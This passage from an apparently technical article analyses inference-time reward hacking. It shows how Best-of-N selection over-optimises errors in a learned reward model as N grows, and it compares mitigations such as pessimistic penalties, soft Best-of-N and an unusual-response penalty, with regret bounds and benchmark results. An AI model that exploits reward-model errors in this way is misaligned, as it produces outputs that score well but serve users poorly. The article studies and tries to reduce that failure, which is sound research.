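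For the exact target policy, the argument about regret is short. If its coverage coefficient is K, the learned reward can overestimate it by at most √K × ε, while the penalty costs it β × K/2. The difference between the two is never more than ε²/(2β), whatever K is. Adding the terms for the comparison policy gives

regret ≤ √C × ε + β × C/2 + ε²/(2β)

The best β is ε/√C, which makes the bound 2√C × ε. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.063, compared with about 0.2 for Best-of-N. Huang and colleagues proved that the sampled version satisfies the same bound, up to a constant factor, for every sufficiently large N. If its performance starts out better than the bound guarantees, it can still decline as N grows, but only to the guaranteed level.

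They also showed that any method with this guarantee needs at least about 1/ε draws. InferenceTimePessimism needs a number proportional to 1/ε, again up to a logarithmic factor, whereas the best N for Best-of-N grows only as 1/ε^(2/3).

The algorithm has a better worst case than best-of-N, but it can still earn less. In the rare-state example, the recommended β is about 0.01. With this β and unlimited draws, the algorithm picks the overestimated state 0.5% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.497. Best-of-N earns more than that for any N from 2 to about 50, although its reward falls to almost nothing as N grows.

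### What the guarantees assume

To choose β by the formula, a designer has to know ε, the average error, and C, the coverage coefficient of a policy that nobody has. If a mistake in either makes β ten times too large or too small in the case above, the limit on regret rises from 0.063 to 0.19, about what Best-of-N achieves with the right N.

The theorem also uses the error on the particular prompt, whereas designers who measure the error usually average it over many prompts. A reward model with an average squared error of 0.0001 could be perfect on 99 prompts out of 100 and have a squared error of 0.01 on the last one. Its root-mean-square error on that prompt would be 0.1, ten times the overall value of 0.01. As with all coverage bounds, the error also has to be small on responses from the policy that supplies the samples.

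### Tests on mathematics questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and on harder questions from two other benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They generated about 20,000 responses to each question and repeatedly drew samples from these. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single response, with N fixed at 8,192:

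| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, Best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini, pessimism | Mistral-7B, Best-of-N | Mistral-7B, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| Armo-RM, about 8 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model, where Best-of-N did worse than taking a single response. With the strongest reward model, Mistral-7B's result was about ten points lower with pessimism than with Best-of-N. The pattern was the same for Mistral-7B on MATH. With OASST, the change was −20% for Best-of-N and +10% for pessimism, while with Armo-RM it was +102% and +91%.

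These figures favour pessimism, because the researchers tuned β for each comparison but not N. They report that Best-of-N performs about as well when N is tuned too. They attribute this to the best policy on such tasks, which picks among the correct answers in proportion to how often the reference policy gives them. Every correct answer then becomes more likely by the same factor, so the worst ratio equals the average one and Best-of-N has its stronger guarantee. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs. A small trial on open-ended questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, was too noisy to separate the methods.

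The researchers also looked at how the reward models scored Gemma-2-2B's answers to one GSM8K question. Armo-RM scored at least one correct answer above every wrong one, so drawing more samples could only help, and a penalty would needlessly hurt performance.

### Soft Best-of-N

Soft Best-of-N is a simpler way to limit how strongly selection favours high learned rewards. It chooses at random among the N samples, with probabilities proportional to exp(learned reward/β). A very small β gives ordinary Best-of-N, and a very large β amounts to drawing a single sample. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for bounded rewards, the method's expected reward approaches that of the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength β, with a relative gap that shrinks like 1/N.

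Soft Best-of-N therefore stops getting greedier as N grows, but it has the same weakness as the KL penalty. If β is too small, it still mostly picks the overestimated state in the rare-state example when N is large.

In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) bounded its regret. Their measure of reward error lies between the mean and the largest squared error, and moves towards the largest as β shrinks. Their bound for ordinary Best-of-N depends on the largest error. They point out that it stays finite as N grows, unlike the bound of Huang and colleagues, but regret cannot exceed 1 anyway if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

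Both of their bounds also include the coverage coefficient of the policy that maximises the learned reward, the term that pessimistic methods were designed to remove. In the rare-state example, this coefficient is 10,000. With unlimited draws, the bounds on regret are about 101 for Best-of-N and 34 for the soft version at β = 0.1, so neither is informative.

Their experiment is more encouraging. They drew responses from OLMo-2 1B, a small language model, and used another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, performance fell at large N, and the soft version reduced the decline. With a strong reward model, there was little decline to correct.

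Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the decline as a winner's curse and offer a way to choose N or β using a set of responses whose true rewards are known. Their method relies on a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses whose learned reward ranks between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, or in the top 0.001%, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then about 0.10 with one draw, 0.95 with 50, 0.10 with 10,000 and almost 1 with a million. The theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the learned reward rises. Without that assumption, a search for the best N or β may stop at a peak that isn't the highest.

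They also propose drawing N from a Poisson distribution and adding 1. If the learned rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the resulting policy is within a KL divergence of 0.007 of the KL-penalised policy with the same average learned reward.

### Win rates instead of rewards

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the earlier case against Best-of-N depends on what one measures. Block also co-wrote that earlier analysis. People usually judge language models by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's response beats another, and reward models learn from comparisons too. Doubling every learned reward changes the average error but not which response Best-of-N picks.

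They instead measure how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two reference responses is better. In the rare-state example, this pairwise error is about 0.0002. Reward errors lower the win rate by at most about N times the pairwise error, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and Best-of-N with the right N is close to the best that any sampling method can do. The earlier lower bound relied on rare responses with very high true rewards, and missing these hardly affects the win rate.

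The true reward from Best-of-N still falls when N is too large, so Sriraman and Block suggest keeping the best-scoring 1/M of the draws, where the designer must choose M, and returning one at random. However large N is, no response then becomes much more than M times as likely as in a single draw. With 10,000 draws and M = 10 in the rare-state example, on average one of the 1,000 responses kept is the overestimated state. The method returns that state 0.1% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.4995, compared with 0.184 for Best-of-N.

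They also prove that the chi-squared method can have many times the win-rate regret of this rule, and they say that tuned Best-of-N mostly did better in practice, in accuracy or in the number of samples needed. But a win rate counts a disastrous response the same as one that is slightly worse than its rival. Sriraman and Block show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward, so their result gives little assurance when a rare mistake could do great harm.

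### A penalty for unusual responses

The methods above limit how far the whole distribution of responses can move. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider the chi-squared version too conservative because it treats all unlikely responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. They subtract a separate penalty from each response's score.

To calculate the penalty, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Where its predictions are poor, the response is probably unlike those it was trained on, and the penalty is large. They trained this network only on responses to GSM8K questions, then also tested it on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The responses came from Llama-3.2-3B and the reward model was OASST. Each cell shows accuracy at the best N, then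 at N = 512:

| Responses ranked by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Learned reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, the benefit came from picking typical answers, and selection worked best when it ignored the learned reward. The choice of features also matters. When the small network learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, GSM8K accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9% rather than 81.0% at the same penalty strength.

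Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats Best-of-N, but only for a simplified setting where the true reward is linear, and they call their assumptions somewhat strong. The penalty also depends on how unusual a response looks. If a reward model overrates long answers and long answers are common, the small network will predict their features well and the penalty will be low.
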